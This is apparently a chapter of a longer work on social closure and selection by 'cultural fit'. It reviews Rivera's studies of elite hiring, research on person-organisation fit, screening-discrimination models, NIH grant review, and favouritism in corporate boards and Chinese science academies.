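Sociologists disagree about how far entry requirements reflect the needs of the job. Tholen attributes to mainstream economics the view that employers ask for degrees because work has become more skilled. He contrasts this with the view of the American sociologist Randall Collins, who held that managers and professionals learn most of their skills at work, so degrees mainly allow educated people to shut out others. *The Sociogenomics of Social Stratification and General Theories of Inequality* makes a more cautious case for closure, arguing that selection may be based on efficiency, but not only on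 efficiency. This is easier to believe than either extreme, since almost everyone accepts that surgeons' training is relevant to surgery.

Christian cites research by Kim Weeden (2002) that explains differences in pay partly by barriers to entering an occupation. But we can't tell from higher pay either whether the barriers created a monopoly or improved the service. A monopoly would be expected to raise pay, but if the barriers kept out bad practitioners, customers might also pay more for the better service.

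Asking whether a rule tests real competence doesn't help much either, because a test can measure something that matters and still be much easier for some people to prepare for. *Do Professions Remain Analytically Distinct From Non‐Professional Occupations?* describes how professions moved from patronage and "gentlemanly behaviour" to examinations and training, and argues that the new standards still favour people with upper-class connections and manners.

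More telling evidence comes from what members do when protecting quality conflicts with protecting privilege. Members who care mainly about quality can be expected to accept other proof of the same competence, and to apply new requirements to themselves as well as to newcomers. If privilege matters more to them, they can be expected to prefer requirements that exempt sitting members, and to tighten them when seats become more valuable, even if the work is no harder. A limit on numbers is more suspicious than a pass mark because it turns away people who meet the standard. It still doesn't prove that members are protecting privilege, since a small body may argue better than a large one, and a prize given to everyone competent would no longer pick out the best.

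## How do elite firms judge cultural fit?

Closure theory doesn't specify which trait a group will require for entry. At the American firms that the sociologist Lauren Rivera studied, one of the main requirements was that candidates seem similar to current employees in their pastimes, background and manner, which employers call cultural fit. Rivera argues that interviewers used fit to guess whether they would enjoy a candidate's company and to judge the candidate's merit. They often sincerely believed that the candidate most like them was the best one.

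Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, examined how top investment banks, law firms and management consultancies hired for entry-level professional jobs. Between 2006 and 2008 she interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry, from partners to human resources managers. She asked what they looked for and what they had thought of recent candidates. Those who screened résumés also assessed invented ones aloud. The invented candidates had all attended selective universities and had good enough grades, but they differed in sex, ethnicity, university, previous employer and pastimes. Because several details varied at once, she used the résumés to prompt discussion rather than as an experiment.

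She also spent nine months in 2006 and 2007 as an unpaid intern in the recruiting department of a firm she calls Holt Halliday. She helped run events, questioned interviewers after they met candidates, and sat in on the meetings where the interviewers decided whom to hire. The firm and her university's ethics rules kept her out of the interviews.

Rivera had planned to study gender and turned to similarity only after noticing how often people brought it up in interviews. She is therefore less likely to have led them to the subject, but she also drew her theory from the same interviews that support it, so her study is better at showing how similarity can affect a hiring choice than at measuring how much it does.

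These firms all hire in much the same way. Students at a short list of prestigious universities apply, the firm screens their résumés, and one or two employees interview each remaining candidate for 20 to 45 minutes. Those who do well have three to six more interviews. The interviewers are working bankers, lawyers and consultants with little training in interviewing. They may later have to work closely with the people they choose, which makes them more like the members of a self-electing body than personnel staff would be.

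### Fit as an official criterion

The firms required interviewers to assess fit along with technical and communication skills. The interviewers in Rivera's study mostly used "fit" to mean how candidates liked to spend their time outside the office. This differs from person-organisation fit, personnel psychologists' term for a match between someone's work values and the organisation's.

One of the invented candidates, Blake, listed lacrosse, squash and rowing on his résumé. A hiring manager at a law firm that thought of itself as "scrappy" laughed at the list and turned him down, although his grades were high enough and he had relevant work experience, which is rare among law students. A manager at a more genteel investment bank picked him, saying that lacrosse would help him get on with people on the trading floor. The two managers were filling different jobs, so the comparison is imperfect,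 but neither gave a reason that had much to do with the work. A lawyer at another firm said that his colleagues were rather boring, so he usually passed over anyone with a strong passion outside work.

People who screened résumés tended to compare candidates with the firm's typical employee. In interviews they more often compared candidates with themselves, reasoning that anyone who got on with them would get on with their colleagues. About four-fifths of these evaluators used some version of what they called the airplane test, in which they considered whether they would mind being stranded at an airport with the candidate.

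Interviewers gave two main reasons for caring about cultural fit. The first was mainly about their own enjoyment: they worked more than 65 hours a week, often while travelling, and wanted colleagues who would make that time pleasant. They also thought that people who fitted in would stay longer, which mattered because most new employees left within four years. This is a business reason, and somebody could check it by comparing how long different kinds of employees stay.

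Once fit is an official criterion, people can apply it without believing in it. One consultant told Rivera that she didn't think fit should count at all, but she scored it because her firm wanted her to. A psychologist might test her for a preference for people like herself and find none, but she would still be helping the firm select them.

Fit is not quite the same as likeness, though. Rivera notes that interviewers sometimes felt a candidate fitted even when the two had little in common, and a funny candidate could presumably pass the airplane test anyway. But the feeling often came from discovering a shared experience, and many interviewers searched the résumé for one before they asked about anything else.

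### One's own career as the model of merit

Firms also gave interviewers no clear standard for judging qualities such as drive, and many interviewers used their own careers as a guide. A consultant whom Rivera calls Jake, a former college athlete, ranked the two athletes first among the invented candidates and declined to interview others with higher grades, more prestigious universities and relevant experience. He said he knew how much commitment top-level college sport takes, but was less sure what it takes to edit a student newspaper or run a club.

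Interviewers who had done well at university also tended to think grades important, while those who had done less well discounted them. One lawyer ignored her firm's policy on grades because her own grades had been uneven and she had still become a good lawyer. In consulting and banking, people with degrees in finance or engineering thought these degrees were the best preparation, and people without them disagreed.

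This was usually deliberate. The interviewers had no reliable way to predict who would do well, so they reasoned that people with experience like their own probably would, since they had been fairly successful themselves. Kanter's managers wanted someone predictable, while Rivera's interviewers took similarity as evidence of ability. That evidence is weak, because both groups rarely found out how the people they rejected would have done.

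An interviewer who shares a candidate's background can sometimes judge the candidate's record better. A banker who had been to Yale knew that a degree called "ethics, politics, and economics", which others might think easy, was one of the most competitive there. But such knowledge should lower the ratings of weak candidates as well as raise those of strong ones, and Rivera does mention cases where an interviewer recognised a degree as easy and marked the candidate down. If likeness affected ratings only through this knowledge, it would make them more accurate but not higher on average. Rivera judged that likeness generally raised ratings more than the extra information could explain, though she relied on what interviewers told her and had no independent measure of the candidates' quality.

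### Someone to fight for the candidate

The firms interviewed so many people that mild approval from everyone was not enough, and a candidate usually needed one interviewer who would argue for them in the final meeting. Interviewers used romantic language to describe the enthusiasm this required, and said that having something in common with a candidate was one of the things most likely to produce it.

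Vishal, a banker, had fought for a candidate only once. The candidate was rather shy but very determined, and many of Vishal's colleagues wanted someone more like a confident private-school boy from the East Coast. Vishal, who thought of himself as soft-spoken and not typical of the bank, championed the candidate, who got the job.

Vishal favoured someone like himself, and this made the bank slightly more varied. Favouring people like oneself makes a group uniform only if the people choosing are already alike, or if the unusual ones have no say. Because candidates needed a champion, Vishal had more influence than he would have had in a simple majority vote. Any colleague who felt as strongly about lacrosse players presumably had the same influence.

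Interviewers' enthusiasm for a candidate could also affect how they judged skill. One banking director told Rivera that he skipped the numerical questions when he was getting on really well with a candidate, so that he could report afterwards that the interview had gone well. His report would have described a good candidate without showing that he had left out part of the test.

Nearly everyone Rivera interviewed relied on similarity in some way when discussing candidates. Without being prompted, 117 of the 120 treated similarity as fit with the firm. At least 94 treated it as a sign of merit, and at least 94 described the excitement it produced.

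### Lawyers, bankers and consultants

Rivera's comparison of the three industries gives some reason to doubt a natural defence of cultural fit, which is that it measures people skills. According to this defence, consultants and lawyers have to deal with clients and work in teams, so whether a candidate is pleasant company may matter to the job. Rivera asked all 120 interviewees to rank the criteria they used in job interviews, and counted how many put fit first.

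| Industry | Teamwork and client contact in the first years | What the interview tests | Ranked fit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Least | Conversation only | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Investment banks | In between | Conversation and basic questions about finance | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Consultancies | Most | Short conversation, then a business problem lasting 20 to 30 minutes | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Interviewers seem to have meant something other than people skills by "fit". Fit mattered least in consulting, where new employees spend the most time with clients and colleagues, and most in law firms, whose new recruits need people skills least. Interviewers also had a separate category for dealing with clients, which they called "polish" or "presence", and they thought a firm could teach this but not fit.

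The ranking reflects the information the interviewers had. A lawyer who has chatted with a candidate for half an hour has learned little except whether the chat was enjoyable. A consultant has also watched the candidate work through a business problem, and one consultant said that even a candidate who fit perfectly would be rejected for failing it badly. Kanter's theory would predict roughly this pattern. It also suggests that structured assessment can weaken the preference for fit, though 40% of the consultants still put fit first. One of them had advanced a candidate who did poorly on the problem, writing on the form that the candidate would soon be everyone's best friend.

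The gap between law firms and consultancies is too large to put down to chance if we treat Rivera's interviewees as a random sample, which they weren't quite, since she found some of them through referrals. The gap between law firms and banks is only four people and could easily be chance. A more serious problem is that the industries differ in other ways. People who become consultants may care more about analytical ability, and that might be why consultancies test for it. A firm that introduced a skill test and changed nothing else would provide better evidence.

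These are also people's own reports of what they valued, and people can be wrong about how they make decisions. Rivera thought that her background, as a woman with an Ivy League education and mixed ethnic and religious origins, might have encouraged interviewees to stress high-status pastimes and to speak up for diversity. They stressed the pastimes but did not speak up for diversity. Her time at Holt provides a partial check on the interviews. In one meeting there, a manager said that a candidate had done well on the business problem and was very articulate. But the manager also said he was too intellectual for the firm, because he was so interested in eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film, and Holt did not invite him back.

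Rivera also considers whether the firms used fit only because their applicants were otherwise indistinguishable, since nearly all came from elite universities. She replies that they still differed in class rank, relevant coursework, test scores and writing skills, and that the firms could have looked harder at any of these. At Holt, nothing on candidates' résumés predicted how well they did in interviews or whether the firm hired them. This second point is weaker than it looks, because once a firm has removed everyone with poor grades, the remaining differences in grades are small and may well predict little, even if the interviewers judge carefully.

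### Varied applicants, similar hires

The firms Rivera studied spent a good deal of money on attracting women and ethnic minorities, and also looked for recruits with similar personalities and tastes. Their managers saw no conflict between the two. The hiring manager of one law firm proudly repeated a new recruit's remark, made after a weekend away with the others, that they were all different in their own ways but all had the same personalities.

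Rivera heard interviewers at Holt discuss candidates and concluded that they strongly favoured people who shared their pastimes and manner. Hiring rates by sex and ethnicity would not have revealed this preference, because women and ethnic minorities were more likely to be hired than men and white applicants, although most of the interviewers were white or male.

Both things could be true because, among these applicants, pastimes and careers had little to do with sex or ethnicity. Women applying to Holt were more likely than men to be competitive athletes or former investment bankers, and applicants from ethnic minorities were more likely than white applicants to have been undergraduates at an Ivy League university. A manager who favoured athletes therefore did not keep women out. Rivera suggests this may be because the firm considered only students who had already got into an elite university.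 She expects selecting on taste to produce more sex or racial bias where tastes differ more by sex or race.

However, the hiring rates don't show that Holt was free of such bias. If the women who applied were stronger candidates on average, the firm could have hired them at a higher rate than men while still holding them to a higher standard. It could also have given them extra credit to meet its diversity goals.

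Rivera argues that sociologists have come to use both homophily and homosocial reproduction to mean preferences based on sex and race, whereas Kanter, and Lazarsfeld and Merton before her, also meant shared culture. A 2011 review by Allen Huffcutt, which Rivera cites, gives some support for looking beyond sex and race. It found that being of the same sex or race as the interviewer sometimes raised a candidate's rating, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. Most interviews in the firms Rivera studied paired a white interviewer with a white candidate, or a man with a man, and similarity in sex or race can't explain why an interviewer preferred one white man to another.

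### What the right pastimes cost

The pastimes were much more closely tied to social class. Rivera developed this point in her book *Pedigree: How Elite Students Get Elite Jobs* (2015), which draws on the same interviews and fieldwork. According to Kellogg Insight's *A Tilted Playing Field* (2015), her business school's account of the book, Rivera thinks the firms look for the best candidates and don't set out to hire rich people. But their idea of merit includes accomplishments that take years of time and money, much of it from parents.

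In an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell, Rivera called extracurricular activities a "double filter on social class". According to Farrell's account of her argument in *Why are working class kids less likely to get elite jobs?*, elite universities give these activities a lot of weight in admissions, so teenagers who concentrate on their studies are less likely to get in. The firms recruit almost entirely from those universities and then use the same kind of activities to screen résumés. A student who has to work long hours to pay the bills is at a disadvantage at both stages. Casual participation doesn't help much, because interviewers looked for intensive involvement and asked questions to check that it was genuine.

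A firm's choice of universities probably excludes more people than any interviewer does. Some firms spend a million dollars a year recruiting at their favourite universities. They also send staff to diversity fairs, but Kellogg Insight describes these as "false doors" for most attendees, because the firms hardly ever hire from other universities. The Conversation's *Class ceiling in workplace suppresses the American dream*, a review of the book, adds that recruiters believe employees from prestigious universities raise the firm's own status. Recruiting this way is a fairly clear modern case of closure for prestige. The interviewers' preference for squash players is harder to describe as protecting a monopoly, since they seem to have gained only good company from it.

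The business problems that consultancies set in interviews make interviewers depend less on whether they like a candidate, but they may still favour the better-off. Candidates have to present their answers in a particular style, which they learn most easily from people who already work in consulting, and students at less prestigious universities seldom know any.

Some people from modest backgrounds do get in. Kellogg Insight mentions an interviewer, herself a single mother, who championed a candidate raised by a single mother. The same process helped Vishal's shy candidate. Rivera considers such cases rare because they depend on an unusual candidate happening to meet an unusual interviewer.

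The book also casts doubt on the firms' claim that people who fit in will stay. Kellogg Insight reports some evidence that recruits from upper-class backgrounds may be less likely to enjoy the work or to stay beyond the first year or two. Rivera attributes this partly to a belief, more common in that class, that work should be a passion, which makes a junior job's dull tasks harder to bear. If she is right, selecting for fit may be increasing turnover.

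### Invented applicants

Interviews and fieldwork can't establish how a candidate with the same qualifications but different pastimes would have fared. Rivera and Tilcsik (2016), in *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, came much closer with a matched-application study. They sent applications from fictitious law students to 316 offices of large American law firms. They kept education, grades and work experience the same on every résumé and randomly varied the applicant's sex and signs of social class. The upper-class version listed interests such as sailing, polo and classical music, while the lower-class version listed interests such as country music and track and field.

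| Applicant | Offices that offered an interview: upper-class signs | Offices that offered an interview: lower-class signs |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 16% | 1% |
| Woman | 4% | 6% |

Each version of the résumé went to about 79 offices, so these percentages correspond to roughly 13, 1, 3 and 5 interviews. The difference between the two men is much too large to be due to chance. The difference between the two women is about two interviews, too few to support much of a conclusion. If Rivera and Tilcsik had varied only the applicant's sex, they might have missed the pattern, because men overall got interviews from about 9% of offices and women from about 5%, a gap that could also be due to chance.

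To find out why, they ran a survey experiment and interviewed lawyers at large firms. The lawyers thought that upper-class applicants of both sexes would fit in better with a large firm's culture and clients. But they also suspected that upper-class women were less committed to a demanding full-time career, which cancelled the women's advantage. So a stereotype that had nothing to do with shared hobbies could outweigh a woman's apparent fit.

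This seems to conflict with the results at Holt, where women did better than men. But Holt was a single firm choosing among real applicants, who differed in ability and experience, whereas the experiment held qualifications constant. Holt's figures also cover the whole process up to the job offer, while the experiment measured only invitations to interview. Finally, the experiment used applicants from less prestigious law schools, whom such firms rarely consider, so their class may have mattered more.

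The experiment shows that signs of class affected who got an interview, at least for men. It doesn't show that lawyers favoured people like themselves, because Rivera and Tilcsik didn't compare how upper-class and lower-class lawyers responded to the same résumé. A lawyer from a poor family might also prefer the polo player if he thinks clients will. His choice would then reflect a shared prejudice, or perhaps a commercial calculation, rather than a preference for people like himself.

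### Choosing an equal

All this evidence concerns junior employees, and Rivera says that likeness might matter either more or less when people choose someone of equal or higher rank. It might matter more because a trustee or an academician may stay for decades and has a vote, so an uncongenial one causes the others more trouble than a junior recruit would. Most of the recruits Rivera studied would leave within four years. It might matter less because a senior candidate has a longer record, which leaves less need to guess at ability from shared interests such as rowing.

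The interviewers Rivera studied also did not choose whom they met. She thinks cultural likeness might count for less in interviews if interviewers picked the candidates themselves. The outcome wouldn't necessarily be less biased, because, like the founders of the Royal Society, they might already have selected for likeness when they drew up the list.

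## Can choosing for fit be good judgement?

Rivera's interviewers often took similarity to themselves as evidence of ability when they had little other evidence. That was probably a mistake, but choosing similar people may not always be one. Colleagues who share an organisation's values may work better and stay longer. Selectors may judge people from their own background more accurately. And a group with a mission could lose it by admitting members who don't believe in it. Someone could accept any of these arguments without disliking outsiders or wanting to protect an advantage.

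### Do shared values improve people's work?

Personnel psychologists study shared values as part of person-organisation fit. A typical study asks people which values describe them and which describe the organisation, and compares the answers. *Consequences of Individuals’ Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) combined 172 studies of several kinds of fit, 110 of which covered fit with the organisation. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) combined results from 46 sources to test whether employers could justify using fit to choose staff.

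Both found that people who fit better tend to be happier in their jobs, but not much better at them.

| Correlation of person-organisation fit with | Kristof-Brown and colleagues | Arthur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Actually staying | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Overall performance | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Performance of the job's own tasks | 0.13 | 0.10 |
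| Helping colleagues and the organisation | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Even the higher estimate for overall performance, 0.15, is small. If fit and performance both follow a normal distribution, someone in the better-fitting half of the staff has about a 55% chance of being in the better-performing half. For general mental ability, which correlates at 0.51 with performance in research that Arthur and colleagues cite, the chance is about 67%.

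The figures for helping colleagues look more promising, but they may largely reflect who did the rating. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between fit and helpfulness when the same person rated both, but only 0.06 when different people did, although that second figure comes from just three studies. People who feel they belong may simply rate their own conduct favourably.

Fit is only weakly linked to performance, and the link seems to depend mostly on people's attitudes to their work. When Arthur and colleagues controlled for satisfaction, commitment and intention to leave, the correlation fell from 0.15 to 0.06. An employer who selects on fit may therefore be selecting more for how much people will enjoy the job than for how well they will do it. That could still be worth something, but most organisations would not call it selecting on merit.

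These studies may understate the value of fit, because every performance study Arthur and colleagues found used people who already had the job. Organisations might have turned away the worst misfits, or the misfits might have left, so that the studies compared people who fit well with people who fit fairly well. But the link between fit and attitudes was no weaker among existing employees than among applicants, so there is no clear sign that this happened.

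A better argument for choosing people who fit is that they may stay longer. When Arthur and colleagues looked only at shared values, the correlation with staying was 0.38, though this came from only five results covering 942 people. An organisation that spends years training people could reasonably care whether they stay.

The firms Rivera studied also hoped that people who fitted in would stay, but they mostly judged pastimes and manner. Evidence about values doesn't support that practice. In Kristof-Brown and colleagues' analysis, a match in values correlated at 0.51 with job satisfaction, while a match in personality correlated at only 0.08, based on five studies with 548 people in total. Kristof-Brown and colleagues also distinguish supplementary fit, where a person resembles the organisation, from complementary fit, where the person supplies something it lacks. An accountant who joins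 a board of engineers may be a very good complementary fit.

Arthur and colleagues note that several advocates of fit argue it helps the organisation as a whole, even if it does little for any one person's performance. They also note that an influential 1991 article proposing to hire for the organisation instead of the job offered no data for this view. The advocates may be right, but studies of individual employees can't establish that.

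### Learning to fit

People can also come to fit after they join. In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) studied more than ten million internal e-mails from a mid-sized technology firm. They measured fit by how closely each employee's language matched that of the colleagues they wrote to, rather than by self-report, and tracked how the match changed over time.

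This measure predicted how well employees did at the firm. Patterns of adaptation also differed between employees who stayed, those who left by choice and those who were forced out. Many employees evidently moved towards or away from their colleagues' way of writing after they arrived, so choosing the right people need not be the firm's only way to get fit.

This weakens the case for demanding fit at the start, since a newcomer who doesn't seem to fit at interview may adapt later. Some of the case remains, because adopting colleagues' language is presumably easier than adopting their values, and someone may write like everyone else while disagreeing with them. The correlation with success also doesn't show that adaptation caused the success. Employees who were doing well might have felt more at home and begun to write like their colleagues as a result.

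### Reading some candidates better than others

Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, offer a defence that doesn't depend on similar people being better colleagues. They show that a selector can end up favouring her own group even if she has no preference for it and everybody knows the groups are equally good. This can happen if she judges her own group more accurately and picks the best candidate from a large pool. *Screening Discrimination in a Broader Context* (2016) explains that the model represents this greater accuracy as more signals, or separate pieces of information, about candidates from her own group.

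Suppose, using invented numbers, that a selector has ten candidates from her own group and ten from another. True quality is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. What she learns about the candidates explains 80% of the variance in quality in her own group, but only 40% in the other.

When a careful selector has weak evidence about a candidate, she moves her estimate towards the average. If an unfamiliar candidate looks brilliant, for example, she allows for the chance that she has misread him. Her estimates are therefore more spread out for her own group, with a standard deviation of √0.8 (about 0.89), than for the other group, where it is √0.4 (about 0.63).

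The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So the best candidate in each group has an expected estimate of:

- own group: 1.54 × √0.8 ≈ 1.38
- other group: 1.54 × √0.4 ≈ 0.97

She chooses a candidate from her own group about 73% of the time, even though the candidate who is actually best is equally likely to come from either group. Enlarging the pool to make selection fairer would make this imbalance worse. She would choose from each group half the time if each had only one candidate, but from her own about 93% of the time if each had a hundred.

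The same reasoning gives the opposite result at the bottom of the list. She can also recognise weakness more clearly in her own group, so the worst candidate there has an expected estimate of −1.38, against −0.97 for the worst in the other group. A body that rejected only the few candidates who looked worst would therefore reject more of its own kind.

If evaluators simply had better information about candidates like themselves, their ratings of those candidates would be more spread out but no higher on average. Better information was therefore probably not the whole explanation for the higher ratings that Rivera described.

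The selector in the example is choosing sensibly given what she knows, but the body would do better if she knew more. The person she chooses has an expected true quality of about 1.48, compared with about 1.67 if she could judge the other group as well as her own. A second selector from the other group could supply the missing information if the two shared their estimates honestly. So under this model a selector can have good grounds for picking the similar candidate, but the body also has a good reason to want selectors who are not all alike.

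It also takes the difference in information as given, while real selectors decide how closely to examine candidates. *Equilibrium Screening and Categorical Inequality* (Weibull, 2021) models a screener who chooses how carefully to examine each candidate, and candidates who choose how much effort to put into acquiring skills. Otherwise identical people in different categories can then receive different treatment. This might sustain itself, because if selectors barely examine a group, its members have less reason to prepare, and if few of them prepare, selectors have less reason to examine them. A board may therefore be right that it can't judge outsiders, but have helped to cause the problem. Weibull finds that a quota can sometimes break this pattern and increase both screening and investment in skills.

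Cornell and Welch expect their effect mainly where quality is important but difficult to observe. Kanter expected managers to rely on similar people under the same conditions. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), who sent 36,880 applications to American employers, use a model in which discrimination rises with the evaluator's discretion. More favouritism in senior appointments would fit all three explanations, so finding it doesn't show whether selectors lacked information, wanted someone they could trust or had more freedom to do as they liked.

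### Better informed and more biased

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li separated the effects of information and bias among scientists who review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their expertise improved funding decisions at least as much as their bias harmed them.

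To find the bias, Li needed applicants of similar quality who differed in their connections to influential reviewers. She treated a reviewer's citation of an applicant's work as a sign that the two worked in related areas. Permanent members of review committees have more influence than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. The paper's appendix reports that the distribution of quality was statistically similar across these groups, for example among applicants cited by two temporary reviewers, by two permanent ones or by one of each. So if applicants cited by more permanent members did better, differences in quality couldn't easily explain it.

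Evidence of expertise comes from how well a reviewer distinguishes good projects from bad ones in her own area. A biased reviewer with no expertise gives both the same advantage. If she also knows the area well, she should tell them apart better than an outsider would. Li found signs of both bias and expertise, and warns that a funder that seeks impartial reviewers to reduce bias could make worse decisions.

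This is the best evidence here for letting people judge work close to their own, but it supports relying on only a fairly narrow kind of likeness. Working on similar problems helps a reviewer understand a proposal, while sharing the applicant's interest in sailing doesn't. A common background can sometimes make a record easier to interpret, as it did for the banker who knew which Yale degrees were hard, but members need to be able to say what it helps them see in the record.

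NIH reviewers also don't choose their own colleagues. If a reviewer overrates a project in her area, one grant goes to the wrong person, but when members of a self-electing body overrate a candidate, they gain a colleague who may share their bias and will help choose the next member.

Li's comparison of benefits and costs also leaves out people who never apply. In the American Economic Association's account of the research, she gives the example of a student from a minority group or a rural college who sees a "clubby" field and decides not to enter it. Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, reports a related worry that a researcher who expects bias may put less work into her research and application. If a self-electing body treats good outsiders unfairly at first, its members could truthfully say some years later that few good outsiders apply.

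### When a mission needs believers

Some groups need members who share their beliefs, and may use a value screen, which is a requirement that candidates already share the group's mission or beliefs. A refugee charity has good reason to screen for trustees who care about refugees, because trustees spend money and set priorities with little supervision, and no rule can list every decision that would betray the charity's purpose. Even an able trustee who wanted the charity to do something else could do harm.

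The argument is stronger when members choose their successors and no owner can replace them, as in a charity whose trustees are its only voting members. If a majority stops believing in the mission, it can appoint more people who don't believe in it, and the remaining believers may never regain control. A law or a regulator may stop the most serious departures from the charity's purpose, but probably won't stop a gradual loss of interest in it.

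A value screen will still make a body more uniform in other ways. Suppose a charity has 100 possible trustees, 20 of whom have the same profession as the current trustees. Twelve of these 20 share the charity's belief, and so do 12 of the other 80. An accurate value screen therefore raises that profession's proportion of the candidates from a fifth to half, even if the trustees don't care about profession. But if they then choose members of that profession nine times out of ten, the screen explains only part of the result.

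The more common problem is that members can't see beliefs and have to guess. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that job offers correlated at 0.50 with people's direct judgements of fit, but at only 0.03 with fit that researchers calculated by comparing a person's characteristics with the organisation's. For intentions to hire, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.18. So employers were mostly responding to something other than the match researchers had measured. They might have noticed real qualities that the questionnaires missed, or they might have liked a candidate for some other reason and then said that the candidate fitted.

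If trustees judge commitment by how comfortable a conversation felt, they can end up selecting for similar manners instead of shared values, even if the stated rule stays the same. A candidate who knows the members' friends and uses their vocabulary will sound committed, and an opportunist with the right contacts can learn to do this more easily than a sincere stranger.

The screen also becomes harder to defend as the required belief gets more detailed. The refugee charity needs trustees who want refugees to be safe. It has less reason to insist that they agree on whether to spend money on legal advice or housing, and almost none to require that they have worked at the same two organisations as the chair. Beliefs about how to achieve a goal depend on evidence, and members who already agree may have learned from the same people. Work at particular organisations might be good evidence of commitment,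 but accepting no other evidence would exclude committed people who worked elsewhere.

Looking at who fails would help show whether a screen tests for values. If it does, some candidates with the usual background should fail because they don't care about the mission, and some with an unusual background should pass. If a body has never turned down a well-connected candidate for lack of commitment, outsiders have little reason to believe that it is testing for commitment.

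Written questions about values and evidence of past choices would probably be more reliable than a general impression, though candidates can exaggerate on paper as well. Measuring fit doesn't necessarily exclude minority groups more than other tests do. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1995 study of firefighters in which the average gap between black and white people was 0.39 standard deviations on a measure of fit, compared with 1.05 on a traditional multiple-choice test. They found very little other research on the question.

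A gentler approach is to describe the mission accurately and let people who dislike it withdraw. *Job-Fit Measures*, guidance from the American government's personnel office (OPM), describes using fit this way early in an application. It also mentions using fit to reject people, but says research on that use is "still in its infancy". Self-selection won't stop someone who wants a seat in order to change the mission, so a body with determined opponents may need a stricter screen.

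### Choosing people who check others

The case for fit changes when a group's job is to check someone else's work. Suppose a committee reviews the safety of a hospital's surgeons and chooses its own new members. Its members' satisfaction matters mainly because unhappy people may leave. Long-serving members are useful because they know how the hospital works, but they may also have made friends with the surgeons. None of the research on fit and performance measured how well people find faults in others' work, so the small correlations it found may not apply here. Helpfulness to colleagues, the kind of performance most closely linked to fit, could also make a member slower to object.

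Adapting to the group carries a similar risk. The technology firm may have gained from employees who learned to communicate like their colleagues. The hospital committee also needs its members to understand one another, but if a newcomer adopts the committee's assumptions along with its vocabulary, the committee may lose what it appointed her to contribute.

The argument from information is stronger. A surgeon can notice a dangerous technique that a lawyer would miss. Li's results suggest that excluding everyone who works in the area would be a mistake, but also that surgeons will be too generous to surgery resembling their own. The committee should therefore want some members who know surgery well, but this argument gives it no reason to want only surgeons, or surgeons who trained with the people they review. The Cornell and Welch model also supports adding selectors who can recognise a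 good statistician or nurse, since surgeons may not be able to tell which of the unfamiliar candidates is best.

A value screen also remains justified if it covers only the values members need for the work of checking. The committee can fairly require members to care about patients' safety and to be willing to report a respected surgeon. It can't fairly require them to believe in advance that the hospital is safe, or that it is dangerous, because finding that out is the committee's job. Similarly, a group overseeing AI can fairly require new members to want to prevent serious harm, since that is part of its purpose, but not to agree with current members about which harms are likely.

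## Do boards and academies elect people like themselves?

Boards and academies sometimes elect people like themselves, but not on every trait. In China's science academies, candidates did better if an influential member came from their home town, and academics in Spain were far more likely to win promotion if their former thesis adviser sat on the committee. But two American academies with mostly male members have recently elected women at several times the rate of men with similar records.

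### Whom do new directors resemble?

Many chief executives influence who joins the board that is supposed to supervise them. Westphal and Zajac (1995), in *Who Shall Govern?*, found that new directors tended to be demographically similar to the chief executive at companies where the chief executive had more power than the board, and to the existing directors at companies where the board had more power.

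This comparison avoids part of the baseline problem, because a narrow candidate pool would make newcomers resemble the existing directors no matter who held power. Whom they resemble instead changes with who holds power, which suggests that somebody was choosing. But power isn't assigned at random. A chief executive may be powerful because the company has done well in his line of business, and such a company might want more directors from that line anyway.

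Zajac and Westphal (1996), in *Who Shall Succeed?*, found a similar pattern when boards replaced the chief executive. More powerful boards were more likely to choose a successor who was demographically more like them than the previous chief executive had been.

Chief executives also tended to get more generous pay contracts from boards that resembled them. That gives a chief executive a reason to want similar directors even if he trusts others just as much, so the 1995 results fit closure theory as well as Kanter's. It would help to know whether chief executives still picked similar directors when the board had no control over their pay.

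A demographic profile doesn't show whether a new director was an old friend or a stranger with a similar background. Studies of academics suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

### Home towns and China's academies

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering hold elections every two years. *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2017) examined the elections from 2001 to 2013. Each academy has separate departments for different fields, and a standing committee of 15 to 23 fellows oversees each department's election. Fisman and colleagues counted a candidate as connected if he came from the same city as someone on that committee, which was true of one candidate in ten.

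Connected candidates won 19.6% of the time, compared with 13.7% for the rest. Fisman and colleagues estimated that a connection raised a candidate's chance of winning by 5.3 percentage points, or 39%, over the whole period, after adjusting for age, publications, official rank and other differences.

Candidates did better when they shared a home city with a committee member in their own department. Sharing one with an ordinary fellow in the department, or with a committee member in another department, made no difference. When a city gained a committee member, its candidates' success rate rose from 14.7% to 21.3%, and when it lost one, the rate fell from 18.3% to 12.8%. Some cities may produce many good chemists, who both sit on committees and win elections, but that supply is unlikely to change quickly enough to explain these shifts.

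Elections have two stages, and the connection helped only in the second. In the first, fellows judge candidates by mail, using written assessments. Connected candidates got through slightly less often than others (38.8% against 40.6%), and candidates with better publication records got through more often. In the second stage, fellows meet and vote in person. Of the connected candidates who got that far, 49.4% won, compared with 32.2% of the others, and publication records now made little difference. Fisman and colleagues think lobbying is easier in a closed meeting. Voting against an influential colleague's favourite is also harder when that colleague is in the room.

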